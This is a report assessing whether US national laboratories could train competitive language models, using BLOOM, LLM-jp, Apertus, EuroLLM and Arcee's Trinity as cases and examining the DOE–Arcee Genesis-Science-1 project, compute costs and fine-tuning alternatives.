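BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022, had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Hundreds of researchers built it in a collaboration called BigScience. According to *BLOOM* (2022), training took three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. French research agencies granted about a million GPU-hours, worth roughly €3 million.

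BigScience trained BLOOM on 366 billion tokens, which comes to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than the seven main runs by DOE laboratories and Intel combined. Google had used about six times as much for PaLM, the largest published run of the period, so BLOOM counts as frontier-scale for its time. The Japanese, Swiss and European projects that followed did not come as close to the frontier.

Anyone could download BLOOM, whereas Meta gave its similar OPT-175B only to approved researchers. But a Stanford comparison later in 2022 ranked BLOOM below OPT on English tasks. In February 2023, Meta's LLaMA outperformed both. Its 13-billion-parameter version scored about 47 percent on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with about 39 percent for BLOOM, and took a fifth as much computation to train.

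BigScience trained BLOOM on only two tokens per parameter. Less than three weeks after training began, DeepMind published its finding that about 20 worked better, but a team with a single grant of machine time can't easily start again.

### Japan's 172-billion-parameter model

The National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo leads LLM-jp, a consortium that had more than 1,500 participants from universities and companies by mid-2024. *LLM-jp* (2024) describes a trial of a model of about 175 billion parameters on ABCI, a public AI supercomputer. The trial had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error that can ruin a training run. The consortium then won support from GENIAC, an economy ministry programme, and trained its 172-billion-parameter model on rented cloud processors. The project is therefore better evidence of what a publicly led team can do than of what public supercomputers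 can produce.

*Dango* (2026), a language-learning study that reused the consortium's software, reports that the models in this series trained on 2.1 trillion tokens. Training the largest on that many tokens took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It came out on 24 December 2024, and the institute reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests. GPT-3.5 was two years old by then, and Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, had matched it on mostly English tests a year earlier.

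Two days later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which used about 1.5 times as much training computation and matched the best open-weight models. The extra computation can explain only a small part of the difference in performance.

The Japanese model's parameters take up 344 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which probably kept many people from running it. In May 2025 the consortium released smaller models with extra training on instructions and answers. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the consortium's fourth generation of models.

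### Training Apertus on a shared machine

Switzerland offers the best-documented case. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17 and 70 other contributors. They trained the models on Alps, a CSCS supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each chip has about the same peak 16-bit speed as an H100, so Alps has less AI training capacity than Frontier and about a fifth as much as Aurora.

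Both versions trained on 15 trillion tokens. The larger one used up to 4,096 GPUs and took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, 80 times as much computation as AuroraGPT-7B. At full scale, each GPU processed 723 tokens a second, which implies about 33 percent utilisation, close to what Oak Ridge measured on Frontier. Scaling efficiency, a separate measure, was 80 percent.

At 723 tokens a second each, 4,096 GPUs would finish the run in 59 days, but the team estimated that it would realistically take about 90 with overheads. Other estimates that assume uninterrupted running probably need a similar allowance. On Solstice, a run the size of Grok 4's would then take about 110 days instead of 73.

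*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that training speed at first varied greatly from run to run, largely because other users were reading and writing files on the same disks. Moving the training data to flash storage fixed most of this. The project also disturbed other users. Converting the text to tokens slowed the shared file system, and when researchers checked which websites had opted out of AI training, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack.

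A bug in the Linux kernel kept crashing nodes. Developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel version that CSCS had validated for Alps still contained it. A storm also interrupted the lake-water cooling, and at times other priority projects used most of the machine.

Something failed every few hours, so the team saved its work every 250 updates. When training ran at full speed, a crash lost at most about 24 minutes of progress. Jobs could run for 48 hours, and each one queued the next. CSCS could also move nodes between groups of users by changing labels in its management software. It did this to give Apertus more GPUs before deadlines and to keep training going slowly when others needed the machine.

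The computing time came from a national programme. The Swiss AI Initiative's *4th Large Project Call* (2026) dates the programme to December 2023, when CSCS committed more than 10 million GPU-hours and the group of federal universities and institutes added 20 million Swiss francs. The 70-billion-parameter run used about 6 million of those hours, or 6 percent of Alps's annual capacity. Electricity for the training phase cost more than a million francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*.

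### How good Apertus was

The developers used only openly available data and removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including from older copies of the web. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, by the project's co-leader, Schlag (2026), reports that this removed 8 percent of the English data and 4 percent of the non-English data. To keep the model from reciting its sources, the training software ignored some tokens when calculating the error. This worked even for passages repeated 128 times in training, except for famous texts such as the Bible, which appear on the web in many slightly different versions.

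Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the finished model against others. All scores are percentages.

| Model (release) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Competition maths (MATH) | Programming (MBPP) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (September 2025) | 69.6 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 75.2 | 58.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B (March 2025) | 77.9 | 44.3 | 41.8 | 86.0 | 52.9 |
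| EuroLLM-22B (2025 preview) | 65.3 | 38.0 | 43.0 | 72.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 32B (April 2025) | 83.7 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 87.2 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 87.5 | 60.3 | 75.6 | 90.8 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (September 2024) | 86.6 | 67.8 | 74.6 | 86.3 | 70.0 |

Qwen2.5 was a year old and beat Apertus on every test in the table, so Apertus lagged the best open-weight models by at least a year. Llama 3.3 is the most useful comparison because it has as many parameters as Apertus and Meta trained it on about as many tokens, so its large lead must come mostly from data and training methods.

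Schlag describes Apertus as comparable with Meta's Llama 3 family. That is fair for one set of tests of everyday language understanding, run before post-training, in which Apertus averaged 67.5 percent and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 67.3 percent. The comparison is much too generous to the finished Apertus model. Llama 3.3 scored higher even on questions about Switzerland, with 74.3 percent to Apertus's 67.2 percent, though Apertus was better at translating between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language.

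A group of European universities and companies trained EuroLLM-22B on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, one of the machines in EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme. They won the computing time in a EuroHPC competition for very large projects. The final model came out in December 2025, and the technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), followed in February. Training used about 4 trillion tokens and a twelfth of the computation used for Apertus. Even so, the preview version beat Apertus at competition maths and came close on the other tests. It still scored below Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, with 65.3 percent against 72.4 percent. Other researchers use the EuroLLM models as a standard comparison, but there is little public evidence of wider use.

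The next table compares each project with a very large company training run from the same period. A ratio above ten means the model was not frontier-scale. The lags are rough estimates based on older open-weight models that performed as well or better.

| Model | Source of computing time | Computation (FLOP) | Company run for comparison | Lag behind best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
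| BLOOM (2022) | French research agencies | 3.9 × 10^23 | PaLM, 6 times as much | About two months, in English |
| LLM-jp 172B (2024) | Government-funded cloud | 2.2 × 10^24 | Llama 3.1 405B, 17 times | At least a year |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | National AI programme | 6.7 × 10^24 | Grok 4, 74 times | At least a year |
| EuroLLM-22B (2025) | EuroHPC competition | 5.4 × 10^23 | Grok 4, over 900 times | Well over a year |

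### Why post-training was harder

Some of Apertus's weakness comes from pretraining, since Llama 3.1 70B was already 11 points ahead on MMLU before either model had any post-training. But much of the gap in maths and programming comes from post-training. Most rival developers had used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers, but the Swiss team had not yet done so. It finished pretraining in early August 2025 and released the models in early September, which left little time for elaborate post-training.

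OLMo 2 32B is evidence that neither openness nor limited computing power was Apertus's main obstacle. The Allen Institute for AI also published its data and code, and it trained OLMo 2 32B with less than a fifth of the computation used for Apertus. Unlike Apertus, OLMo 2 32B was trained with verifiable rewards, and it was clearly better at maths, general knowledge and following instructions.

Reinforcement learning also suits a scientific supercomputer less well than pretraining does. In pretraining, all the processors run the same program on data prepared in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning some run copies of the model that write answers while others score the answers and update the parameters. Coles and colleagues had to combine several fast-changing software packages that few people had tried on thousands of GPUs, and building one working version could take ten hours.

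One bug made programs on the same node occasionally pick the same network port and crash. The chance was only about 0.6 percent per node, but across 256 nodes the chance of at least one collision was 1 − 0.994^256, or about 78 percent. A team could easily miss such a fault in small tests.

The successor, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining the larger model on 2 trillion more tokens, adding the ability to process images and audio, and using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An optional thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, raised the smaller model's maths scores by up to 20 points.

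The larger model still scored only 56.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 84.8. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the larger model also can't call other software in thinking mode, which seriously limits its use as an agent. Better post-training has therefore helped but hasn't made up for a weaker base model. The next full version is due in 2027.

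### Who uses Apertus

People had downloaded Apertus more than 4 million times by September 2026, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Downloads are a poor measure of use, but Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate confidential documents, and a Basel newsroom uses it to search parliamentary transcripts, according to ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026). AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages because researchers there could check exactly what data had gone into it.

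Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* reports that one measure of answer quality rose from 40 percent to 59 percent with the new version, compared with 87 percent for a commercial OpenAI model. Liip had not used Apertus for any client. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that builds on Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

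Most of these users wanted privacy, support for less common languages or a full record of the training data rather than the most capable model. DOE has similar needs in its classified and regulatory work, so it might use a laboratory's model there even if the companies' models were more capable.

### What would carry over to DOE

Much of the engineering would carry over to US national laboratories. Alps uses the same Slingshot network as Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, and the Swiss engineers helped find a fault that left urgent control messages waiting behind bulk data. The public version of the network software now includes the fix. The Finnish-led Poro project had already trained a 34-billion-parameter model on LUMI, a EuroHPC machine with the same AMD chips as Frontier. At 35 percent utilisation, Frontier could repeat the training run for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model in about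 15 days, or three and a half weeks if we use the Swiss team's allowance for overheads.

DOE could also copy how Switzerland allocates computing time. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* (2026) sets aside 10 to 20 million GPU-hours for AI projects in 2026, with two competitions a year for large ones. AI teams therefore don't have to compete with climate or fusion researchers for each grant, though Lavrovsky acknowledges that people still argue over how much of the public computing time Apertus takes. The Swiss reserve is 11 to 21 percent of Alps's yearly capacity. The same share of Aurora would be 10 to 20 million node-hours, and a frontier-scale run would take about 19 million.

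The Swiss team has published its data-preparation software and training recipes under permissive licences, so a laboratory could start from those. It would probably change the mixture of text, because about 40 percent of Apertus's pretraining data is in languages other than English and DOE would rather have more code and scientific papers. A laboratory could therefore probably score higher than Apertus in English and maths with the same amount of computation.

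European law was a minor constraint because the opt-outs removed so little text. The team's refusal to use restrictively licensed material may have hurt the model more, especially in post-training, and a US laboratory would have to decide how strict to be about licences. DOE also has far more money than the Swiss programme, and the extra money would be most useful for hiring post-training specialists.

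The Swiss also chose an easier goal. "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", Schlag said when version 1.5 came out. A frontier-scale run in late 2026 would need about ten times as much computation as Apertus 70B, and no public supercomputing centre appears to have reported a language-model run of that size.

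## Could a smaller training budget be enough?

A laboratory might not need a frontier-scale training run. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese companies, trained some of the best open-weight models of 2024 and 2025 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, less than a twentieth of what counts as frontier-scale in late 2026. Arcee AI, a small company in San Francisco, used less than half that for its largest model. Arcee is now building Genesis-Science-1 with the Department of Energy (DOE), which should show whether a modest budget can give the laboratories a model worth using.

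### Where the savings come from

Mixture-of-experts models save computation because a router sends each token to only a few of the sub-networks, or experts, in each layer. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters and 256 experts in most of its layers. The router sends each token to four of them, and one further expert processes every token, so only 13 billion parameters are active for each token. Training on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An ordinary model of the same size would have needed 31 times as much, though it would probably have performed better.

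The saving in machine time is smaller than the saving in arithmetic, because all 400 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, and processors lose time sending tokens to the right experts and waiting for the busiest ones. Arcee's 2,048 Nvidia B300s took 33 days, which implies utilisation of only about 10 percent by the rule of six. The Swiss team that trained Apertus, an ordinary model, reached about 33 percent. At those rates, a 31-fold saving in arithmetic becomes roughly a ninefold saving in time.

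Better data lets a model learn more from each token. DatologyAI, which prepared Trinity's data, chose good documents and had other models rewrite them, for example as questions and answers or in the style of a lesson. The rewriting produced more than 8 trillion tokens for the 20-trillion-token mixture from which Arcee drew its 17 trillion. The rewriting also took compute. If a model with 8 billion active parameters wrote all 8 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, it used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Argonne used to pretrain AuroraGPT-7B.

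Developers have also improved the software that adjusts the parameters. Arcee used a newer method called Muon, which helps a model learn faster from the same data and works with larger batches, in Arcee's case up to 134 million tokens. When Oak Ridge tested a trillion-parameter model in 2023, the largest batch its researchers knew of for an open model was 16 million tokens, too few to keep all of Frontier busy. With 134 million, each of the 147 copies of the model that fit on Frontier would get about 446 passages for its 64 pipeline stages, and idle time would be about 14 percent of working time. Arcee's result may not carry over to a different model design, but batch size now looks like a less serious obstacle.

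DeepSeek also saved time by doing most of the calculations for its V3 model with 8-bit numbers. Arcee began Trinity Large with some 8-bit arithmetic but returned to 16 bits when the first runs became unstable. A laboratory training its first large model might well end up using 16 bits too.

Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the new model needs less trial and error to learn how to solve a problem. Developers who have the stronger model's weights can train the new model to match the probability the stronger model gives to every possible next token, which is more informative than the single token that actually came next. Developers who can only buy access collect the stronger model's answers, discard the bad ones and train on the rest. Arcee used stronger "teacher" models to write some of the instructions for Trinity's post-training.

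Together, such methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this amount had halved about every eight months since 2012. If OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 7 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain and the trend continued, an equally capable model would take about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year later. Solstice, the large machine planned for Argonne, could pretrain that model in about five weeks. But the laboratory would need to know all the new methods, some of which companies keep secret, and the companies would have had another year to improve their own models.

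Small models can now score very well. In August, Willison (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, one point below a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. Qwen's small size makes it cheap to run, but training it may not have been cheap. If all its parameters are active and Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for its Qwen3 models in 2025, pretraining took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times as much as Trinity Large's.

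### How close the open-weight developers come

Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The computation used in the largest training runs seems to grow 3.4-fold a year. If only computation mattered, a three-month lag would mean that Moonshot had used about three-quarters as much as the leaders. The best-documented open-weight models used far less than that.

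| Model (release) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
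| Trinity Large (January 2026) | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, matched or beat it on most tests with about a twelfth of the computation. Kimi K2 came out in the same month as xAI's Grok 4, which outside researchers think took about 170 times as much computation to train. At 3.4-fold growth a year, training computation would take more than four years to increase that much. But K2 roughly matched GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI had released only three months earlier.

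None of these models was frontier-scale, so a laboratory could have matched the best open-weight models of 2025 without a frontier-scale run. That is less clear now. Even if Moonshot used ten times as much computation for K3.1 Pro as for K2, the run would have been less than half the size that now counts as frontier-scale. But post-training also uses more computation than it did, and the table doesn't include it.

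Benchmark scores may also overstate how well the followers perform, because developers can prepare for well-known tests and copy a stronger model's answers to similar questions. A model that trails by three months on an index could trail by longer in unfamiliar scientific work. Ergo is not evidence that a small budget is enough, because Amazon owns some of the largest AI clusters in the world. Arcee's position was much closer to a national laboratory's.

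### What Arcee got for $20 million

Until mid-2025, Arcee mostly adapted other developers' models. Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, said in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that 64 H100s had been enough for that work. In July 2025 the company released a 4.5-billion-parameter model of its own and decided to build a much bigger one. Finding a cluster took "quite a while". Atkins's team spent about two months choosing a design from published research, then trained models of 6 billion and 26 billion parameters, the larger mainly to test the design.

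The first attempts to train Trinity Large failed. At first the router spread tokens fairly evenly among the experts, but the load became more and more uneven until some experts collapsed and the model almost stopped improving. Slower learning and other small fixes only delayed the problem. Arcee had paid for just over 30 days on the cluster, so the engineers made six changes at once.

One of them concerned the correction that steers tokens away from overloaded experts. The old version moved by a fixed amount each time, so it could never settle on the right value. The new one made smaller corrections as the load evened out. The engineers also increased the number of ordinary layers at the start of the model from three to six. After that, training stayed stable to the end, but nobody had time to find out which changes had worked. Lockwood had guessed from Arcee's account that the design changes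 came from failed runs, and the technical report confirms it.

The new B300s also had recurring faults, which firmware updates reduced, and an alarm went off if the model went three minutes without completing a training step. In the conference slides *Trinity Large & torchtitan*, Sirovatka (2026) complained that upgrading a standard software library could slow training by 10 percent. Engineers at Argonne have had similar problems with Aurora.

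Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* puts the cost of the whole effort at $20 million, including salaries, data and all four models. The technical report credits about 65 people at Arcee, DatologyAI and Prime Intellect, which managed the processors. DOE could afford a project of this size, because $20 million is a third of the largest single Genesis Mission award, and it has the computers. At 10 percent utilisation, Frontier could do the training computation in 11 days and Lux, Oak Ridge's newest computer, could do it in six. However, Frontier's slower connections might make training a mixture-of-experts model less efficient.

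The first version, Trinity Large Preview, had only light post-training. It scored 87.2 percent on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 85.5 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which was nine months older. It also did better than Maverick in competition maths (24.0 to 19.3) but worse on graduate-level science questions (63.3 to 69.8). Apertus had scored 69.6 on MMLU with five times as much pretraining computation as Trinity. The test conditions may have differed, but the gap between Apertus and Trinity is so wide that data and methods must explain most of it.

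More post-training made a large difference. Atkins said an unfinished reasoning version scored in the mid-eighties on the same maths test and 75 on the science questions. Arcee released a finished version, Trinity Large Thinking, in April 2026.

The reasoning model did less well in independent tests. Artificial Analysis' *Arcee AI* reports that it scored 11 on the Intelligence Index in August, when the much smaller Qwen 3.8 scored 52. On the Vals Index, another set of tests, Arcee's model came 61st of 67. These indexes give more weight to newer and harder work, such as long tasks for agents, than the school-style tests on which the preview did well. Few people seem to use the model. According to Enterprise DNA, it handled 47.5 million tokens on 26 October through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. Fewer than 500 people using 100,000 tokens each would account for that,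 though others may run the weights on their own machines.

Arcee showed that about 65 people with $20 million can train a usable 400-billion-parameter model, which no national laboratory has done. Arcee's model did not match the best open-weight models.

### What the low figures leave out

Published costs often cover only the final run. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 is the rental price of the processors for the official training run, and the company said it excluded earlier research and experiments. Arcee's $20 million figure is more complete. The final pretraining run took about 1.6 million processor-hours, or $6.5 million at an assumed rent of $4 an hour, so about two-thirds of the money went to other things. Even this total omits what DeepSeek, Moonshot and others spent developing the methods Arcee borrowed.

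It also gives little indication of the risk. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Arcee had $30 million in the bank when it decided to build its own models, and spent 65 to 70 percent of its capital on them. A second failure might have put the company out of business. A laboratory would be in less danger of closing, but it would have to explain a failed run to DOE and perhaps to Congress, which could make its managers more cautious than Arcee's.

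Distillation depends on somebody else's frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones, and a government laboratory could hardly ignore those restrictions. It could distil open-weight models instead, where the licence allows, but the strongest are Chinese. Their errors and political biases might pass into the laboratory's model, and DOE would find it harder to call the result independent. Distillation also transfers only what the teacher model can do. A laboratory might surpass the teacher in a field where simulators or experiments can check the answers, but it would have to build those checks itself.

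A follower also tends to stay behind. Atkins said a team can't aim for the standard that exists when it starts, because so much changes in six months. Arcee's main target was the base version of GLM-4.5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in July 2025. The technical report describes Trinity's base model as competitive with that version. But by the time Trinity came out in January 2026, Z.ai had released GLM-4.6 and 4.7, which it built by further post-training. A laboratory would have to release a better model several times a year to stay three months behind the leaders, as Moonshot does.

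A year-old model may be good enough for classified work or for repeating a published analysis. A small budget is easier to defend for these uses than for a general assistant, because scientists can switch to a better assistant whenever a company releases one.

### What DOE and Arcee have announced

Arcee announced the partnership on 22 July 2026. According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the model will be "trillion-parameter-class" and will build on the next generation of Trinity. On 7 August the Department of Energy (DOE) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a wider programme of open-weight models for science, of which Genesis-Science-1 is the first. Other companies can offer models, but the programme's website listed Arcee as its only partner in early September. Reflection AI, another American developer of open models, has a separate agreement with DOE to supply the laboratories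 (Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026)).

Arcee does nearly all the building. It provides the computing power, prepares the data, pretrains and post-trains the model, and writes the software in which it will run. The announcements don't name the computer or its location, and they mention no payment from DOE. Arcee's 22 July post says it has secured the computing power, but its longer announcement says the company "will secure" it, and both invite other firms to offer more. Arcee raised new money in September, at least $150 million according to Dina's account of a Fortune report. Arcee is therefore probably paying for most of the training, in return for data, expert help and the prestige of working with DOE.

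The laboratories supply scientific material, choose the tasks, design the tests and judge the results. Much of their contribution will go into what Arcee calls workbenches, which are copies of real research projects for the model to practise on. The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives examples of what a scientist might inherit, such as an old Fortran program, a half-finished set of simulations and inconsistent logs. A workbench would include the project's code, data, tools, partial results and failures. The model would have to plan the work, run programs, recover from errors, change its approach when the evidence changed, and write a report that another researcher could check.

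The laboratories have most to offer in reinforcement learning, which needs problems with answers that a program or an expert can check. They can make these problems from decades of real simulation campaigns, which few companies have. The model would work in a closed test environment that records every command and change to the code. People would approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of computing time.

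Universities, companies and nonprofits can also use the Department of Energy website, hosted by Argonne, to describe material they could contribute, without sending any files. Reviewers then check, in order, whether the material suits the science, who holds the rights, whether experts are available to support it, whether it will work with the software, and whether the programme wants it. Contributors keep ownership, set terms of use and get early access for testing.

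The timetable was tight. Arcee first set a deadline of 6 August for offers of pretraining data, which DOE extended to 14 August. Offers of post-training material were due on 25 August, with delivery by 14 September. Arcee promised to release the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations before the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by 5 December. Arcee AI's home page, *Building Open Intelligence*, lists three Trinity models and mentions Genesis-Science-1 only as an announcement.

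### How much computation it would take

Arcee has not said how many parameters will be active or how many tokens it will train on. If the model has a trillion parameters and activates the same proportion of them as Trinity Large, about 32.5 billion will be active for each token, nearly the same as in Kimi K2. The table combines this figure with a smaller and a larger guess, and the last column compares each with the frontier-scale threshold of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

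| Estimate | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining (FLOP) | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 billion | 17 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1/34 |
| Middle | 32.5 billion | 20 trillion | 3.9 × 10^24 | 1/18 |
| High | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1/8 |

Genesis-Science-1 is therefore very unlikely to be a frontier-scale model, despite its trillion parameters. To reach the threshold with 32.5 billion active parameters, Arcee would need to train on about 360 trillion tokens. Post-training on long scientific tasks could take a lot of computation, but even if it took as much as pretraining, the high estimate would come to only a quarter of the threshold.

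The middle estimate is still 46 times what Argonne used for AuroraGPT-7B. At Trinity Large's speed, 2,048 B300s would need 97 days. A run that began on 28 August, when the first outside data was due, would have ended on 3 December, leaving almost no time for post-training before the end of the year. Arcee may have a larger cluster or better utilisation. More probably, it started pretraining the next Trinity model on general text well before the laboratories' material arrived, and will add that material in the later stages. DOE asked for data for "midtraining", a stage between pretraining and post-training, which fits this explanation.

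If so, the project tests whether the laboratories' data and tasks can improve a general model, which is a more useful experiment than pretraining on DOE documents alone. A fair test would compare the finished model with the Trinity model it came from, on problems that Arcee never saw, which DOE has asked contributors to provide. Without that comparison, it would be hard to tell whether a good score came entirely from Arcee's general improvements.

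Genesis-Science-1 would also be far from matching the best open-weight models. It might lead on narrower tasks, such as modernising old simulation code, because the laboratories have the examples and the people to judge them. But it would compete there with general models that are already very good at programming.

### Is it a laboratory model?

On its website, DOE calls Genesis-Science-1 "its first open-weight model for scientific research". That is reasonable in one sense, because DOE rarely builds its own equipment. Cray and AMD built Frontier, but people call it Oak Ridge's supercomputer because Oak Ridge set the requirements, tested the machine and runs it. Contractors also operate nearly all the laboratories, so a company's involvement doesn't by itself make the model less of a public project.

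But Oak Ridge spent years specifying Frontier, and the government paid for it. Arcee is choosing the design of Genesis-Science-1, starting from its own product, and is apparently paying for the computing. DOE would have a stronger claim if laboratory staff had worked on the pretraining run, or if the department could decide what Arcee trained next. The announcements describe neither arrangement, but they do give the laboratories real influence over post-training, which matters a great deal for a scientific assistant.

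For a scientist who only wants to run the model, it doesn't matter who trained it, because a laboratory can keep and adapt the weights either way. But the announced release doesn't include the training data or training code, which the laboratory would have if it had trained the model itself. Arcee AI argues that a model's training history matters to institutions such as laboratories, and DOE asks for "transparent provenance". A technical report may not be detailed enough for a regulator who wants a full record.

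Even if Genesis-Science-1 succeeds, it will be weak evidence that national laboratories can train competitive models, because Arcee's engineers, not DOE's, will have learned how to choose the design, keep the experts balanced and rescue a failing run. If Arcee changed direction or went out of business, DOE would keep the weights but would still need someone to train the next version. DOE could reduce that risk cheaply by placing a few laboratory engineers on Arcee's training team and asking for the code and the records of failed runs as part of the deal.

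## Should the laboratories adapt, test and share companies' models instead?

Arcee AI is doing nearly all the training for Genesis-Science-1, and most of the Department of Energy's (DOE) other recent AI work also starts from a model that somebody else trained. Laboratory staff fine-tune open-weight models for their own instruments, test company models for nuclear risks, and use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in their research. This work costs far less than a frontier-scale training run and has produced useful results sooner. The main objection is that it could leave the laboratories dependent on a few companies, but that risk is much smaller with open weights than with a chat service.

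Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, has said that frontier models tailored to science are among the most important outcomes for judging the mission, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*. Laboratories can tailor models that others have pretrained.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and tools

Almost any laboratory has enough computing power to fine-tune a large model. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of laboratory text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9, or 4.2 × 10^20, FLOP. Eight of the GPUs in Lux, Oak Ridge's newest machine, could do that in about 17 hours at 35 percent utilisation. At 14 bytes per parameter, the model would need at least 980 gigabytes of memory during training, and the eight GPUs have about 2,300 in total.

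Low-rank adaptation further reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to each matrix. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67 million parameters. Its correction is the product of two thin matrices, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192, which have 262,000 parameters in total. A laboratory can keep one copy of the base model and load a different correction for each field. The weapons laboratories could also keep secret programmes separate by training one correction on each programme's records and loading it only for people with the right clearance.

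Fine-tuning doesn't make a weak model strong. Prospero, the fusion model from Los Alamos and Nvidia, still scored below the best general models after its extra training. A laboratory also has to repeat the fine-tuning, or at least the testing, whenever it changes the base model.

Lockwood, who advised DOE against training or even fine-tuning trillion-parameter models, suggested distillation instead. A company's best model would generate examples under the guidance of DOE's scientists, and a laboratory would train a small scientific model on them using its own computers. This could work well for tasks such as extracting the properties of materials from papers, where a large model is accurate but too expensive to run on millions of documents. It is less promising for plasma turbulence, because a language model can't supply accurate data about a plasma that nobody has measured or simulated.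 The laboratory would do better to train a turbulence model on its own simulations.

The companies' restrictions on building competing models are another obstacle. A program that sorts fusion papers hardly competes with ChatGPT, but a general research assistant that DOE gave away to every scientist might. For cases in between, a laboratory would need written permission, preferably before it generated large numbers of training examples. It could avoid this problem by distilling an open-weight model whose licence allows it.

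A laboratory can also connect a general model to other software without changing the model's parameters. The model writes the input for a simulation code, reads the results after the code runs, and chooses what to try next. The physics then comes from a program that scientists have already checked, and the laboratory can switch to a better model as soon as one comes out. But somebody who knows the code still has to check the input, because if the model sets a boundary condition wrongly, the code will give a precise answer to the wrong problem.

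### From a month to 15 minutes

One of the largest reported gains from a 2026 Genesis project involves images. Detectors at DOE's X-ray and neutron facilities used to record one image every six seconds, and some now record 100,000 a second. Scientists have to mark the structures in each image, such as cell walls or mineral grains, before they can measure anything. This task, called segmentation, can take weeks for one dataset.

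SYNAPS-I, a project with 60 researchers at five laboratories, automates it using two open-weight models from Meta. DINOv3 learned to recognise visual patterns from unlabelled images, while SAM 3 draws a precise boundary around each object (Meta, 2026). The team had to fine-tune both on images from DOE facilities because general vision models, which learn mostly from ordinary photographs, often fail on scientific images. Mukherjee, Lang and colleagues (2025) reported this problem from earlier work at Berkeley in *Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Segmentation of Scientific Images without AI-Ready Data*.

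The team tested the system on X-ray scans of grapevine stems to study how the vessels that carry water empty during a drought. An expert used to need a month to label the scan from each point in time. With 300 Nvidia A100 GPUs, the system reconstructs the stem in three dimensions and labels the vessels in about 15 minutes, while the scientist is still at the instrument. If a month means 160 working hours, that is 640 times faster. Each scan would use at most 75 GPU-hours, which would cost $150 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

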